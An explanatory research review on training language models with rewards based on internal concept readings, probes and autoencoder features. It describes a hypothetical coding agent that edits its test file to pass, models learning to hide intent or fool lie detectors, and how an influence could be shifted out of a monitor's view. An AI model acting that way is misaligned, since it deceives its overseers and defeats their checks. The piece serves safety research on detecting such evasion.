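This is the nearest example of a presence reward, but nobody chose the 64 variables that the paper calls concepts or wrote descriptions for them, so a developer can't use them to ask for one consideration over another. The score in effect measures whether a solution's internal pattern resembles the patterns that came with correct answers. This is useful for mathematics, but it wouldn't help with an agent that passes its tests for a bad reason, because the agent's attempts would be among the successful examples.

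The network uses information from attention. It picked the correct solution from a pair 78.6% of the time for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 85.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model, but 62.5% and 75.7% when the team shuffled the attention information. Among correct solutions, the score also correlated with another language model's ratings of the reasoning, at 0.40 and 0.36. The score therefore reflects something about the quality of the reasoning beyond whether the final answer is right, though the relationship is fairly weak.

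The effect on the policy is less convincing. Across five combinations of model and algorithm, adding the score raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The average accuracy of a single attempt rose by only about 0.8 points.

Some of the largest gains were on AIME 2025, a competition set of 30 problems, so a gain of 6.7 points means two more problems solved. The smaller model solved 26.7% of the AIME problems at least once when *β* was 0.1 or 0.3, but 16.7% when it was 0.2, compared with 20.0% for ordinary GRPO. The drop at 0.2 is probably due to chance, and Han and colleagues give these scores without error bars. A newer 2-billion-parameter model also gained 4.8 points in mathematics and 3.0 in programming, so the effect may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

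The paper's theoretical argument has a gap too. Attention gives each token a weighted average of vectors from the tokens before it. In a long enough text, different weights can produce the same average, and Han and colleagues conclude that a reward based on text can miss differences in reasoning. But if the averages are identical, so is everything the model computes from them. The difference in attention described in the proof therefore has no effect on the answer, and a developer would want to reward differences that affect what the model does, even if only in other situations.

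### Writing down a contribution reward

For a model with a concept layer like Steerling-8B's, we can write a contribution reward using quantities the layer already calculates. This is only one way to make Guide Labs' proposal precise. At a decision point *t*, the agent chooses an action *a* over an alternative *b*. As before, the contribution of concept *i* to this choice is

*c_i*(*t*) = *k_i*(*t*) × *K_i*·(*W_a* − *W_b*)

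Here *k_i*(*t*) is the concept's activation, *K_i* is its embedding, and *W_a* and *W_b* are the stored lists for the two tokens that separate the actions. The developer lists some concepts as wanted and others as unwanted. For a trajectory *τ*, the total concept score is

*C*(*τ*) = Σ over decision points *t* of [Σ over wanted *i* of *c_i*(*t*) − Σ over unwanted *j* of *c_j*(*t*)]

and the full reward is

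*R*(*τ*) = *R*_task(*τ*) + *λ* *C*(*τ*)

The number *λ* sets the weight of the concept score relative to success at the task. In the earlier example, "the user's instruction" favoured repairing the program by 0.9, and "passing the check" favoured editing the test file by 0.6. Suppose the developer wants the agent to decide with the first concept and not the second, and sets *λ* to 0.5. If the agent repairs the program and passes, its reward is 1 + 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.6), or 1.75. If it edits the test and passes, both contributions change sign, so its reward is 0.25.

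A presence reward would not distinguish these two actions at the decision point. Both concepts are equally active whichever file the agent then chooses, so a penalty for "passing the check" would lower each attempt's reward by the same amount. If every attempt reached that point, the penalty would cancel out when GRPO subtracted the group's average reward.

The simple formula is flawed because it rewards the agent for being tempted. When the agent repairs the program, 0.30 of its 0.75 concept score comes from the pull of "passing the check" towards the test file. If that pull were stronger and the agent still repaired the program, its reward would be higher. A developer can fix this by counting an unwanted concept only when it favours the chosen action, which reduces the reward for the repair to 1.45.

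Adding up the score over decision points causes another problem, because an agent that usually gets a positive score could earn more by making unnecessary decisions, such as opening the same file several times. Averaging the score over decision points removes this incentive. The developer would also need to cap the score, or a high enough score could make up for failing the task.

### The two parts of the gradient

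Whether this reward can change a model's reasons depends on how training uses it. Let *θ* stand for the policy's weights and *p_θ*(*τ*) for the probability that the policy produces trajectory *τ*. Training tries to increase the expected reward,

*J*(*θ*) = Σ over *τ* of *p_θ*(*τ*) *R_θ*(*τ*)

The reward has a subscript because the concept score depends on the weights. With an ordinary task reward, the same trajectory always earns the same amount. With a contribution reward, the same trajectory can earn a different amount after the weights change. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

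∇*J* = Σ over *τ* of *R_θ*(*τ*) ∇*p_θ*(*τ*) + Σ over *τ* of *p_θ*(*τ*) ∇*R_θ*(*τ*)

The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the task reward for a given trajectory doesn't depend on the weights. With E for the average over trajectories that the policy produces, this becomes

∇*J* = E[*R_θ*(*τ*) ∇log *p_θ*(*τ*)] + *λ* E[∇*C_θ*(*τ*)]

We can call the part with log *p_θ* the sampling term. It makes trajectories with high rewards more likely, and it is the part that algorithms like GRPO estimate. We can call the part with ∇*C_θ* the reading term. It changes the weights so that the same text would get a better concept score.

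The sampling term alone can't train a model to make the same choice for better reasons, which is what the proposal most needs. A model without added randomness computes the same hidden state whenever it processes the same text with the same weights. If six attempts have identical text up to the choice and all then repair the program, their concept activations at that point are identical, and so are their scores for the choice. None of the six repairs the program for a better reason than the others, so training can't favor one on that basis.

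In the formula, the sampling term for each trajectory multiplies a fixed direction, ∇log *p_θ*(*τ*), by the reward. Adding a concept score to the task reward changes the term's size but not its direction. The update may change which concepts the model relies on, but only as a by-product of making the trajectory more or less likely.

Written reasoning provides a way around this. One attempt might include the sentence "the user asked for a working program", and another "the developers would notice a change to the test". The hidden states at the decision point will then differ, and the concept scores can differ too. The sampling term can make the higher-scoring reasoning more common, which may lead the model to decide differently or may only teach it to write such sentences. For the two agents that repair the program for different reasons, the sampling term helps only if that difference appears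 in their text.

The concept score can also act less directly, through the weights that different tasks share. If it strengthens repairs on tasks where "the user's instruction" drove the choice, the same internal machinery might become stronger on other tasks. Standard GRPO weakens this effect because it compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same task, so giving a whole group the same bonus for its good reasons would change nothing.

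The attention process reward model also relies on the sampling term alone. It reads the policy's internals, but Han and colleagues add its score to the advantage as a plain number, so any gain comes from making some solutions more common. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs complains that standard reinforcement learning reshapes a model's entire output distribution to optimize a single number. The same complaint would apply to a contribution reward that used only the sampling term.

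The reading term can distinguish between reasons for the same act because it depends on how each concept's contribution would change if the weights changed. In principle, it could make "the user's instruction" contribute more to the repair and "passing the check" contribute less, without requiring the agent to write anything different.

But in Steerling-8B, training could also raise the score without changing the decision. Suppose training changes only the small network that calculates the activations, so that the contribution of "the user's instruction" rises from 0.9 to 1.9. The residual's contribution then falls from 0.1 to −0.9, which keeps the total the same, and the agent still has a 67% chance of repairing the program. With *λ* at 0.5, the reward rises by 0.5, although the agent's behaviour and hidden state have not changed.

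A developer could prevent this failure by freezing the concept layer and the stored token lists, so that the reading term can affect only the rest of the transformer. A penalty on the residual would also help. Even then, the transformer might learn to produce the desired activation without relying on the consideration that the activation is supposed to represent.

### Concepts in game-playing agents

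Agents for simple video games avoid some of these difficulties because their concepts can be exactly defined quantities. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents called SCoBots, built for nine Atari games. A SCoBot starts with a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between a ball and a paddle. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these quantities, and the team then converts the network into a human-readable decision tree.

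Delfosse and colleagues left an unlabelled residual out of the design to keep the agents understandable. They note that Zabounidis and colleagues (2023) had included an optional one in concept-based agents for multi-agent tasks. Zabounidis and colleagues reported that concepts made training more stable and reduced the amount of experience needed.

In Pong, the decision tree revealed a shortcut that nobody had noticed. The agent positioned its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so their heights are more than 99% correlated, and the shortcut works almost perfectly in the normal game.

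When the team made the opponent invisible, the SCoBot fell to the level of random play. Ordinary deep networks did too, although importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that seem to matter to a network, had marked the ball and both paddles as relevant. The problem had not shown up in the normal game's score.

The team fixed the shortcut by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining. The new SCoBot could play both versions of the game. Removing a concept isn't a reward, but it has the same purpose as a contribution reward, which is to stop the agent from deciding on the wrong basis. It also avoids the weakness of the sampling term, because the new agent can't make the same move for the old reason. The method suits Pong because a player can win without knowing where the opponent is, but it wouldn't suit the coding agent, which needs concepts related to tests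 to do its job.

Delfosse and colleagues also built rewards from concepts, using a sum of concept values with chosen weights. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but agents learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earns more points. After the team added a reward based on her distance from the joey, the agents completed the level every time. In Skiing, a reward for speed and for progress towards the flags raised the agents' scores to human level, while deep networks and SCoBots without this reward did worse than random play.

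The rewards in these results depend on what is happening in the game, so the results aren't evidence for concept rewards. The agent playing the kangaroo is rewarded for getting closer to the joey, whether or not the distance influenced its choice. A program could calculate the same reward for a network with no concepts at all. Adding rewards of this type is called reward shaping, and developers have done it for decades. The concept layer mainly makes the rewards easier to write.

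The agents' scores show that a concept bottleneck need not make an agent worse at its task. Averaged over three training runs, SCoBots at least matched deep networks on all nine games and did slightly better on five. The comparison favours SCoBots somewhat, because a person had removed irrelevant concepts and, in games like Skiing, added rewards, and because the object list came from the game's memory with almost no errors. When the team hid 5% of objects from the agents and added small errors to object positions, the neural-network versions of SCoBots still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

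Another test shows how hard it can be to keep a neural network from using a concept. The team removed all the relations and left only the objects' basic properties. The decision trees got worse at six games, but the neural networks got noticeably worse at only one, Seaquest, because they could work out the relations from those properties. If the team had removed only the distance to the opponent's paddle in Pong and kept the paddle's position, a neural network could have worked out the distance and still used the shortcut.

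Compared with a SCoBot, a language model has far more information in its hidden state from which to rebuild an unwanted concept. Its concept variables also lack a SCoBot's fixed formulas, which prevent training from changing what a concept like "the height of the ball" means in Pong. In a model like Steerling-8B, a learned network computes the activation of "the user's instruction", and further training can change that network.

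## Whether a concept reading stays accurate once a model is trained on it

Even if a developer freezes the network that computes a concept's activation, the rest of the policy still changes, and training favours whatever produces better readings. Critics of training on a model's internals expect this to ruin the readings. Their argument has four steps:

1. A reading is an imperfect proxy. Some hidden states get a good reading even though the model is doing what the developer wanted to prevent.
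2. Training strengthens whatever raises the reward, including changes that improve the reading and nothing else.
3. Moving a computation to a place where the reading misses it can be easier than removing the computation.
4. The reading therefore becomes unreliable in the models that still have the problem, which is where the developer most needs it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his conclusion, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), and argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on its method or on what an interpretability tool reveals about it.

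His reason is that the developer needs the tool to catch misbehaviour. Suppose a probe shows that the coding agent considers altering the test in 5% of its tasks, and the figure falls to zero after the developer trains the agent on the probe's readings. Either the agent has stopped considering it or the probe has stopped detecting it, and the developer can no longer use the probe to find out which.

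Mowshowitz also applies the rule to indirect uses. If a developer keeps the reading out of the reward but discards every training run that ends with bad readings, the developer is still selecting for models with good readings. OpenAI has acknowledged a milder form of the problem. When a monitor of a model's written reasoning catches it cheating on a training task, OpenAI's staff fix the task, but this removes only the cheats that the monitor can catch. OpenAI had not found evidence that this does any harm.

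Yudkowsky claims that training does some of each, so his argument doesn't settle how much a developer gains or loses. That depends on how easy it is to hide a computation and on what the rest of the reward encourages.

### Moving an influence out of view

The earlier choice between two files shows how a model could keep an influence and escape the penalty for it. Suppose that training moves the pull of "passing the check" towards the test file into the unnamed concepts. "Software testing" still contributes nothing to the choice, and the other amounts are as follows:

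| Source | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| The user's instruction | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Passing the check | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Unnamed concepts | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Residual | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | +0.7 | +0.7 |

The agent still edits the test 33% of the time, but it no longer incurs the penalty on "passing the check". A penalty on the residual wouldn't help, because the residual is the same as before, and Guide Labs' combined coverage score wouldn't change either. A developer would have to track the named concepts' share separately to notice the substitution.

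Whether the substitution pays depends on the task. To keep the sums simple, suppose the developer gives no bonus for "the user's instruction" and only penalises "passing the check" when it favours the action the agent took. With *λ* at 0.5, an agent that edits the test loses 0.3. An edited test always passes and earns 1, and so does a repair that works. The average rewards are then:

| What happens to the pull of "passing the check" | Chance of choosing the repair | Average reward if every repair works | Average reward if half of repairs work |
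|---|---:|---:|---:|
| It stays visible | 67% | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| It disappears | 79% | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| It moves to the unnamed concepts | 67% | 1.00 | 0.67 |

If every repair works, removing the pull and hiding it earn the same reward, so the reward favors neither. If half of the repairs fail, hiding the pull earns more, because the agent still edits the test in a third of its attempts and gets the full reward each time. Hiding has the largest advantage on tasks where honest work often fails, which are also the tasks where a developer would expect the most cheating.

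These averages show which outcome earns more, but training may not reach that outcome. The reading term of the gradient would push directly towards a smaller reading, whereas the sampling term could lead to the substitution only through differences in what the agent writes. In either case, the agent wouldn't need to know that it had a concept layer. Steerling-8B's many unnamed concepts leave room for the substitution, but the example shows only that it is arithmetically possible, and the experiments closest to a concept reward used other kinds of reading.

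### A correctness probe as the only reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project report for a Stanford course, gives the clearest example of a reading that failed as a reward. The students used a model with half a billion parameters and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, in which the model has to combine three or four given numbers, using each once, into an equation that equals a target. A short program checks the equation, so the students could always compare the probe's reading with the truth.

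They first trained the model for 100 steps with the checking program as the reward, which raised its accuracy on a small test set from 28.6% to 53.5%. Then they trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning to predict whether the answer would be correct. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, the probe gave the correct one a higher reading about 98% of the time. The figure was about 91% for a probe on the model before this training, so ordinary reinforcement learning had made correctness easier to read from the hidden state.

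The probe also raised accuracy without any further training, from 54.9% to 67.0%, when the students used it to pick the best of 16 attempts at each puzzle.

The students then used the probe's reading as the entire reward and trained for another 100 steps. The average reading rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. A second run started from the model before any reinforcement learning. Its average reading also reached 0.99, and the accuracy of its first answers fell from 29% to 7%.

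The policy had learned a writing style. Correct solutions in the probe's training data often had orderly steps and confirming phrases, so the probe had partly learned to recognise those. The students checked solutions for seven stylistic markers. At the end of the second run, every solution had at least three, compared with 15% of solutions from the model trained on the checking program. Across the second run's solutions, the number of markers had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right.

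This is good evidence that even a very accurate probe can be a poor training target, and that training will exploit its errors. It isn't evidence that a model moves a computation to where the probe can't detect it, since this model got worse at the arithmetic instead. Training used the probe's reading only as a number, as GRPO would, so the failure occurred even though no gradients passed through the probe. The students ran the reward experiment only at the half-billion-parameter scale, although they had also trained a probe for a model three times larger.

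Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that training gave the probe's direction a causal role it had lacked. Before the model was trained on the probe, pushing the hidden state along that direction changed accuracy no more than pushing it in a random direction. After that training, a push of one strength gave accuracy 8 points higher than a random push, but a stronger push gave accuracy 5 points lower. The original test used 97 cases, and 8 points in a sample that size is about eight answers, so the claim needs a larger test.

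The students also propose using the probe to compute a baseline, which they consider safe. A baseline is the amount a reinforcement learning algorithm subtracts from each reward before it updates the policy, like the group average in GRPO. For each attempt, they would subtract the average probe reading of the other attempts in the group. The checking program still supplies the reward, and an attempt can't improve its score by raising its own reading. The reasoning is sound, but they wrote the code without running a comparison, so the design's safety is only theoretical.

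They also tested two other designs. In the first, they multiplied the probe's reading by the checking program's score, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. In the second, they used the probe to discard half of each group of eight attempts before the update. Accuracy on first answers was 61.1% with the first design and 59.8% with the second, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. The policies didn't collapse, but neither gain was statistically significant when they counted one attempt per puzzle.

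Multiplying a concept reading by a test result would give only part of the protection that multiplication gives in Countdown. There, the probe and the checking program both measure correctness, so a misleading reading on a wrong answer earns almost nothing. In the coding case, the test measures whether the program passes, while the concept reading is meant to measure why the agent chose the repair. Multiplying the two would stop an agent from earning a reward for a broken program by having good reasons. But an agent that passes the test could still be rewarded for a false reading of its reasons, because no program checks them.

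### A reading can fail before any training

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, gives an example using Octo, a robot control model, in a simulator. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features inside Octo that were associated with successful outcomes in a small pilot. They then had the system choose the actions with the highest feature scores from several candidates.

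The chosen actions scored much higher on the features than randomly chosen ones, but the robot succeeded in one of four trials either way. Octo by itself succeeded in all four, and a version with the researchers' sampling procedure succeeded in three.

Four trials are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the design is still informative. The researchers never trained Octo, so it could not have learned to hide anything. Selecting strongly for a high reading was apparently enough to stop the reading from predicting success. A developer who used concept readings only to choose among an agent's proposed actions could run into the same problem.

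### When training with a lie detector produced honesty

In the puzzle and robot experiments, no reward favoured misbehaviour over good work. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, deliberately created a reward for lying. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with some facts, a question about them, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, the facts include that an app recommended unsuitable content to underage users. A finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with the app's recommendations, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

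The lie detector was a probe on a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the conversations and used it to help label the rest. They simulated labellers who valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1, and a detected lie at −1, so the policy these labellers would value most lies every time and is never detected. They then trained a reward model on the resulting preferences and trained policies to score well on it.

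Even so, some of the policies became honest. With GRPO, the outcome depended heavily on how many lies the detector caught. When it caught fewer than about 70%, the policies lied in more than 85% of their answers. A policy trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied in only 8% of its answers.

A small change in the tolerance for false alarms can make the difference between a good detector and a bad one. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught roughly 68% of lies when they accepted about one false alarm per 1,000 truthful answers, and about 91% when they accepted one per 100. A company that finds false alarms expensive could therefore choose the lower rate and train its model to deceive.

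The second important condition was a penalty for moving too far from an honest starting model. KL divergence measures this distance by comparing the probabilities that the two models give to the same text. With the detector that caught about 68% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, but with a weak one, around 90% of answers were undetected lies. The penalty mattered much less with the more accurate detector.

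The training method also made a large difference. Policies trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses fixed pairs of answers instead of the policy's own attempts, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detector accuracy. Cundy and Gleave think this is because a DPO policy can't try several answers to the same question and learn which ones succeed. But a concept reward is meant for reinforcement learning, where the policy does learn this way.

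More capable systems may be less honest. Cundy and Gleave attribute the honesty of policies trained with the accurate detector partly to the reward model, which hadn't learned to recognise the few lies that the detector missed. When they used a stronger reward model with access to the exact values, the policies generally lied more. They also note that developers of reasoning models tend to use weak KL penalties. However, they found no clear trend across Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and detectors became more accurate as the models grew.

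The detector read the original model's hidden states, not the policy's own, so the policies gained nothing from changing their own hidden states and evaded it through the text they wrote. This resembles the result with Countdown, and it means that a developer can't prevent evasion just by having the detector read a frozen model.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports a similar result for written reasoning. Penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent.

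### The case that changing behaviour is easier

Prasad and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from their results with RLFR, whose reward came from probes on a frozen copy of Gemma. They write that changing the model's behaviour turned out to be far easier than changing its representations. They therefore reject, at least for their setup, the third step of the objection, that hiding a computation can be the easier change.

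The main evidence is that the reward probes still worked on the trained policy in the one training run where the team checked them. The team also ran the probes that detect false claims on the trained policy as it wrote. About 85% of the claims these probes flagged were false, and they flagged 56% of all the false claims. These probes were clearly still useful, although training had not directly rewarded the policy for changing their readings.

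Freezing the detector can't explain the difference, because Cundy and Gleave also froze theirs and many of their policies still learned to fool it. The other incentives in the reward are a more likely explanation. In RLFR, maintaining a false claim earned nothing and a good retraction or correction earned a lot, whereas in the lie-detector experiment a successful lie earned twice as much as the truth. RLFR also required responses to be readable and on topic, which ruled out some of the stranger ways to get a high score, and training lasted only 360 steps.

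The coding case could resemble either experiment. If the agent can usually repair the program, it loses little reward by leaving the test alone, and a modest penalty may be enough. If repairs usually fail, editing the test earns much more than leaving it alone, as a successful lie did. Prasad and colleagues concede that further training could change their result, and in their post they call it only a first data point.

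Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gives the general form of this reply in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He observes that training usually finds the solution that is easiest to learn. If a model can perform well only by defeating a probe, the probe has to be extremely robust. If the model can also perform well by behaving as intended, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than the intended behaviour is to learn. In the two-option example, the developer could make do with a less robust probe by choosing training tasks on which honest repairs usually work.

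He also argues that the objection would rule out rewards on behaviour too. Every reward is a proxy for what developers want, and developers train on behaviour anyway. He thinks researchers should test empirically whether training on internals does more damage than training on outputs. Some properties, such as a model's reasons for acting, may also be much easier to specify using internals.

A commenter on Nanda's post replied that people want to protect internals for a reason that doesn't apply to behaviour. If a developer trains on behaviour and the model learns to misbehave covertly, the developer can still check its written reasoning, then its hidden states. If the developer trains on the hidden states too, there may be nothing left to check. Nanda answered that internals are a large category. Training may stop a linear probe from working but not a nonlinear one, or stop the probe for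 one concept from working but not the probes for others.

He also doubts that developers would give up as much as critics suppose, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector and considers the use of interpretability in safety audits experimental. This reply challenges the last step of the objection, because losing a reading does little harm if nobody could rely on it. It may be right about the tools available when he wrote. But it's an awkward defence of a concept reward, because the reward needs readings that developers can trust, and developers lose more by damaging readings as those readings improve.

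Nanda and one of his commenters also disagree about which way of training on internals does more damage. Nanda is less worried about adding a probe's score to the reward as a plain number than about differentiating through the probe, which computes how to defeat it. The commenter expects the reverse, because differentiating might defeat only one particular probe, while reinforcement learning on the score might teach the model to avoid a whole family of them. The Countdown and lie detector experiments show that using the score as a plain number can be enough to cause a failure, but neither compared the two methods.

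Researchers also disagree about whether to retrain the probe regularly. Retraining would keep the reading accurate for longer and would probably make the reward more effective. Nanda worries that training against each new probe makes the concept harder for the next one to find, until the model no longer represents it in a way any probe can detect. If the probe is frozen during training, he thinks a developer can probably train a new one afterwards that still finds the concept, though he says researchers need to check this.

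### The comparison with human compassion

Byrnes accepts the objection for language models trained in the obvious way, but he doesn't think it applies to every design. His counterexample is the human brain. A person can feel bad on learning that a friend is suffering, even without seeing or hearing the friend. If feelings like this work as rewards, as Byrnes believes, the brain's reward depends on a belief inside a complicated learned model of the world. Evolution would then have produced a learner that trains on its own internals, yet people can still recognise when their friends are suffering.

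He explains this by separating beliefs, which the brain updates according to how well they predict what happens, from desires, which it updates according to reward. Someone who wants the friend to be well feels bad when they believe the friend is suffering, but the bad feeling does not directly change the belief. Byrnes therefore denies the objection's claim that training must be able to change the computation the reading depends on.

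The separation doesn't stop every kind of evasion. Someone who feels bad about distant suffering can stop reading about it, and the reward will reinforce the habit of avoiding it. Byrnes gives a similar case for AI. If a system happens to form a deceptive plan that a probe misses, the reward will make the system more likely to repeat the plan, even though the reward didn't help create it. He thinks the approach is worth studying but accepts that it may not work.

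Language models also lack this separation to begin with, because the same weights in a transformer contribute to both what it represents about a test file and what it does with the file. The nearest equivalent in Steerling-8B would be to freeze everything that produces the concept activations and train only what turns them into a choice. The readings would stay as accurate as they were, but the training could achieve very little, because the same text would always produce the same activations. Another possibility is to filter the gradient to control which weights each update can change.

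### What OpenAI does with written reasoning

Developers already face the same decision about a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer. OpenAI recommends against putting strong training pressure on this text, so that people can keep using it for monitoring. OpenAI says a model should have space to reason without being punished for "thought crimes". It adds that training on final answers already favours the reasoning most useful for reaching a good answer, so the text should contain what a monitor needs to see.

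To follow this policy, a developer has to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model's work, which is harder than it sounds. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses a case where OpenAI found that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of recent models' training. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. The case suggests that limited accidental pressure may do little harm, but it is weaker evidence about a concept reward, which would apply pressure deliberately throughout training.

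OpenAI's approach leaves the reasoning out of the reward to preserve it as a check. Guide Labs proposes the opposite for concept readings, which would be part of the reward and also be used to monitor the agent. A developer could try to reward concepts and still preserve a check by training on some concepts in the library and keeping the rest for monitoring. However, every reading in Steerling-8B comes from the same hidden state, so training on one concept can affect neighbouring concepts.

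### Checks that would reveal damage

A developer can test for hidden influences by fitting a new probe to the policy after it has been trained with the concept reward. The probe needs new examples, labeled by what the agent actually did. If it predicts when the agent is about to alter the test, but the reading for "passing the check" stays near zero, the information has probably moved somewhere the original reading doesn't measure. If the new probe finds nothing, the result is less conclusive, because the policy might represent the information in a form that this kind of probe can't detect.

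The developer also needs to compare the model with a policy that had the same amount of training without the concept reward, because ordinary training shifts readings too. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiment, a probe from before reinforcement learning scored 0.953 after training on the checking program, while a new probe scored 0.982. The model had not been trained on the old probe, so a gap of that size would not be a sign of evasion.

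With a concept layer, the developer can make a more specific comparison by running the old and new policies on the same saved trajectories. In the two-option example, the contribution of the unnamed concepts would change from +0.3 to −0.3 while "passing the check" fell to zero. The two changes together would be much more suspicious than either alone.

Another check uses a reading that was not used in training, such as a probe at a different layer or for a related concept like concealment. Cundy and Gleave recommend such held-out monitoring. Their results also suggest looking at the full range of scores instead of only counting alarms. Almost all of the answers from one of their deceptive policies scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught these, but with more false alarms. The held-out reading also has to stay out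 of the developer's other decisions, because restarting training until the reading looks good would create the selection pressure that Mowshowitz describes.

The most dependable check is an independent measure of behaviour. Cundy and Gleave measured it with another language model, which could see the facts in each conversation and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. For the coding agent, a developer could inspect which files it changed and run hidden tests, especially on tasks where honest repairs often fail. If the agent no longer receives the penalty but still edits the test in a third of its attempts, the concept reward has changed the reading without changing the behaviour.

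A single check early in training could easily miss the problem. At step 30 of the Countdown run that started from the trained model, the average reading was 0.55 and accuracy was about 53%, so the probe still looked like a fair estimate of accuracy. By step 60, the reading had risen to 0.95 and accuracy had fallen to 39%.

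## Selecting concepts in the data and the gradient instead of the reward

A developer can also influence which concepts a model learns without rewarding it for any reading. The training examples for a coding agent might include sound repairs and a few edited tests, and ordinary training would teach the agent both. The developer could remove the examples with edited tests before training, or keep them and block part of what the agent would learn from them. Training then doesn't reward the model for changing a reading, so in principle the reading should stay accurate.

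### Splitting an update into parts

Goodfire calls this approach intentional design in its February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. The essay's example is a model trained on basic maths written in the voice of a pirate. The model gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate, because the same update to its weights causes both changes.

A sparse autoencoder can show the lessons separately. During training, the gradient *g*(*t*) gives the effect that a small change in the hidden state at token *t* would have on the model's error. For a feature *i* with direction *v_i* and activation *f_i*(*t*), Goodfire calculates

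average over tokens *t* of *f_i*(*t*) × (*g*(*t*)·*v_i*)

A large value suggests that training on the text would noticeably strengthen or weaken the feature. In the pirate example, the affected features also included encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So". A developer could accept the maths and reject the other features, and a language model given a written constitution could make this kind of choice for every example.

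Applying only some parts of an update is harder than finding them. Goodfire acknowledges that the obvious method, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient, fails because the model learns to express the concept another way. The company says better algorithms exist, but its essay doesn't describe one. The essay's main evidence is the work on hallucinations by Prasad and colleagues, which used a reward instead of selecting parts of an update.

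### Removing a direction while the model learns

An earlier method removes the concept from the hidden state instead of the gradient. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) chooses directions that represent unwanted concepts and projects them out during fine-tuning. For one direction *v* of length 1, the hidden state *h* becomes *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, so later layers have to learn the task without that direction.

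They tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model give badly misaligned answers to general questions. They fine-tuned a model on code with security flaws. With the ablation, the model still learned to write such code but gave a tenth as many misaligned answers as without the ablation.

In an earlier workshop paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), the team removed a model's reliance on gender in a task where gender was a misleading cue. The method worked less well when each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions and the model had to learn which one to answer, succeeding in 10 of 16 versions of that task.

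These results are better than Goodfire's warning about deleted directions would suggest. But *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a concept removed from the hidden state can also return elsewhere in the model if it still helps with the training task. How well concept ablation works therefore probably depends on how much the task rewards the unwanted concept and how long training lasts.

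### Finding what a dataset would teach

Both methods require someone to know which concepts are unwanted. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) look for these concepts in the data before training begins. They studied Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs of answers. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected answer, and DPO trains the policy to favour the chosen one.

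The team first ran a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters over the pairs and recorded which autoencoder features were active in each answer. Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the team grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters.

It then sorted the pairs by the clusters active in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen. If the sorting had used the choice, the next comparison would have been circular. Within a pair, a feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the chosen answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over a cluster's features gives a score *u*, and the team calculates

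Δ = (average *u* inside a group of pairs) − (average *u* outside it)

Suppose a cluster for altering tests averages +0.30 among pairs about failing programs and +0.05 elsewhere. The difference, Δ, is 0.25, which suggests that the labels favour altering tests specifically when a program fails. Subtracting the average elsewhere is important because chosen answers may be longer and activate more features of every kind.

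A second search starts with groups of similar prompts and identifies which clusters are favoured in the chosen answers within each group. The software ranks the results, and a language model describes each cluster. A person then reads sample pairs and decides what the model being trained should not learn. Bhalla and colleagues made these decisions themselves in their case studies, so the results don't show how well other developers would choose.

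For broad patterns, the predictions explained 90% of the variation across clusters in how the model's answers changed after DPO. For patterns tied to particular kinds of prompt, they explained 58%, partly because each kind often makes up only about 0.1% of the data. Both figures come from tests on Dolci prompts, so the predictions may be worse for unfamiliar requests.

Some of the findings would have been hard for a person to guess. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a post about the same work, describes a group of pairs that rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Other pairs rewarded praise for nonsensical physics, or compliance with harmful requests presented as fiction.

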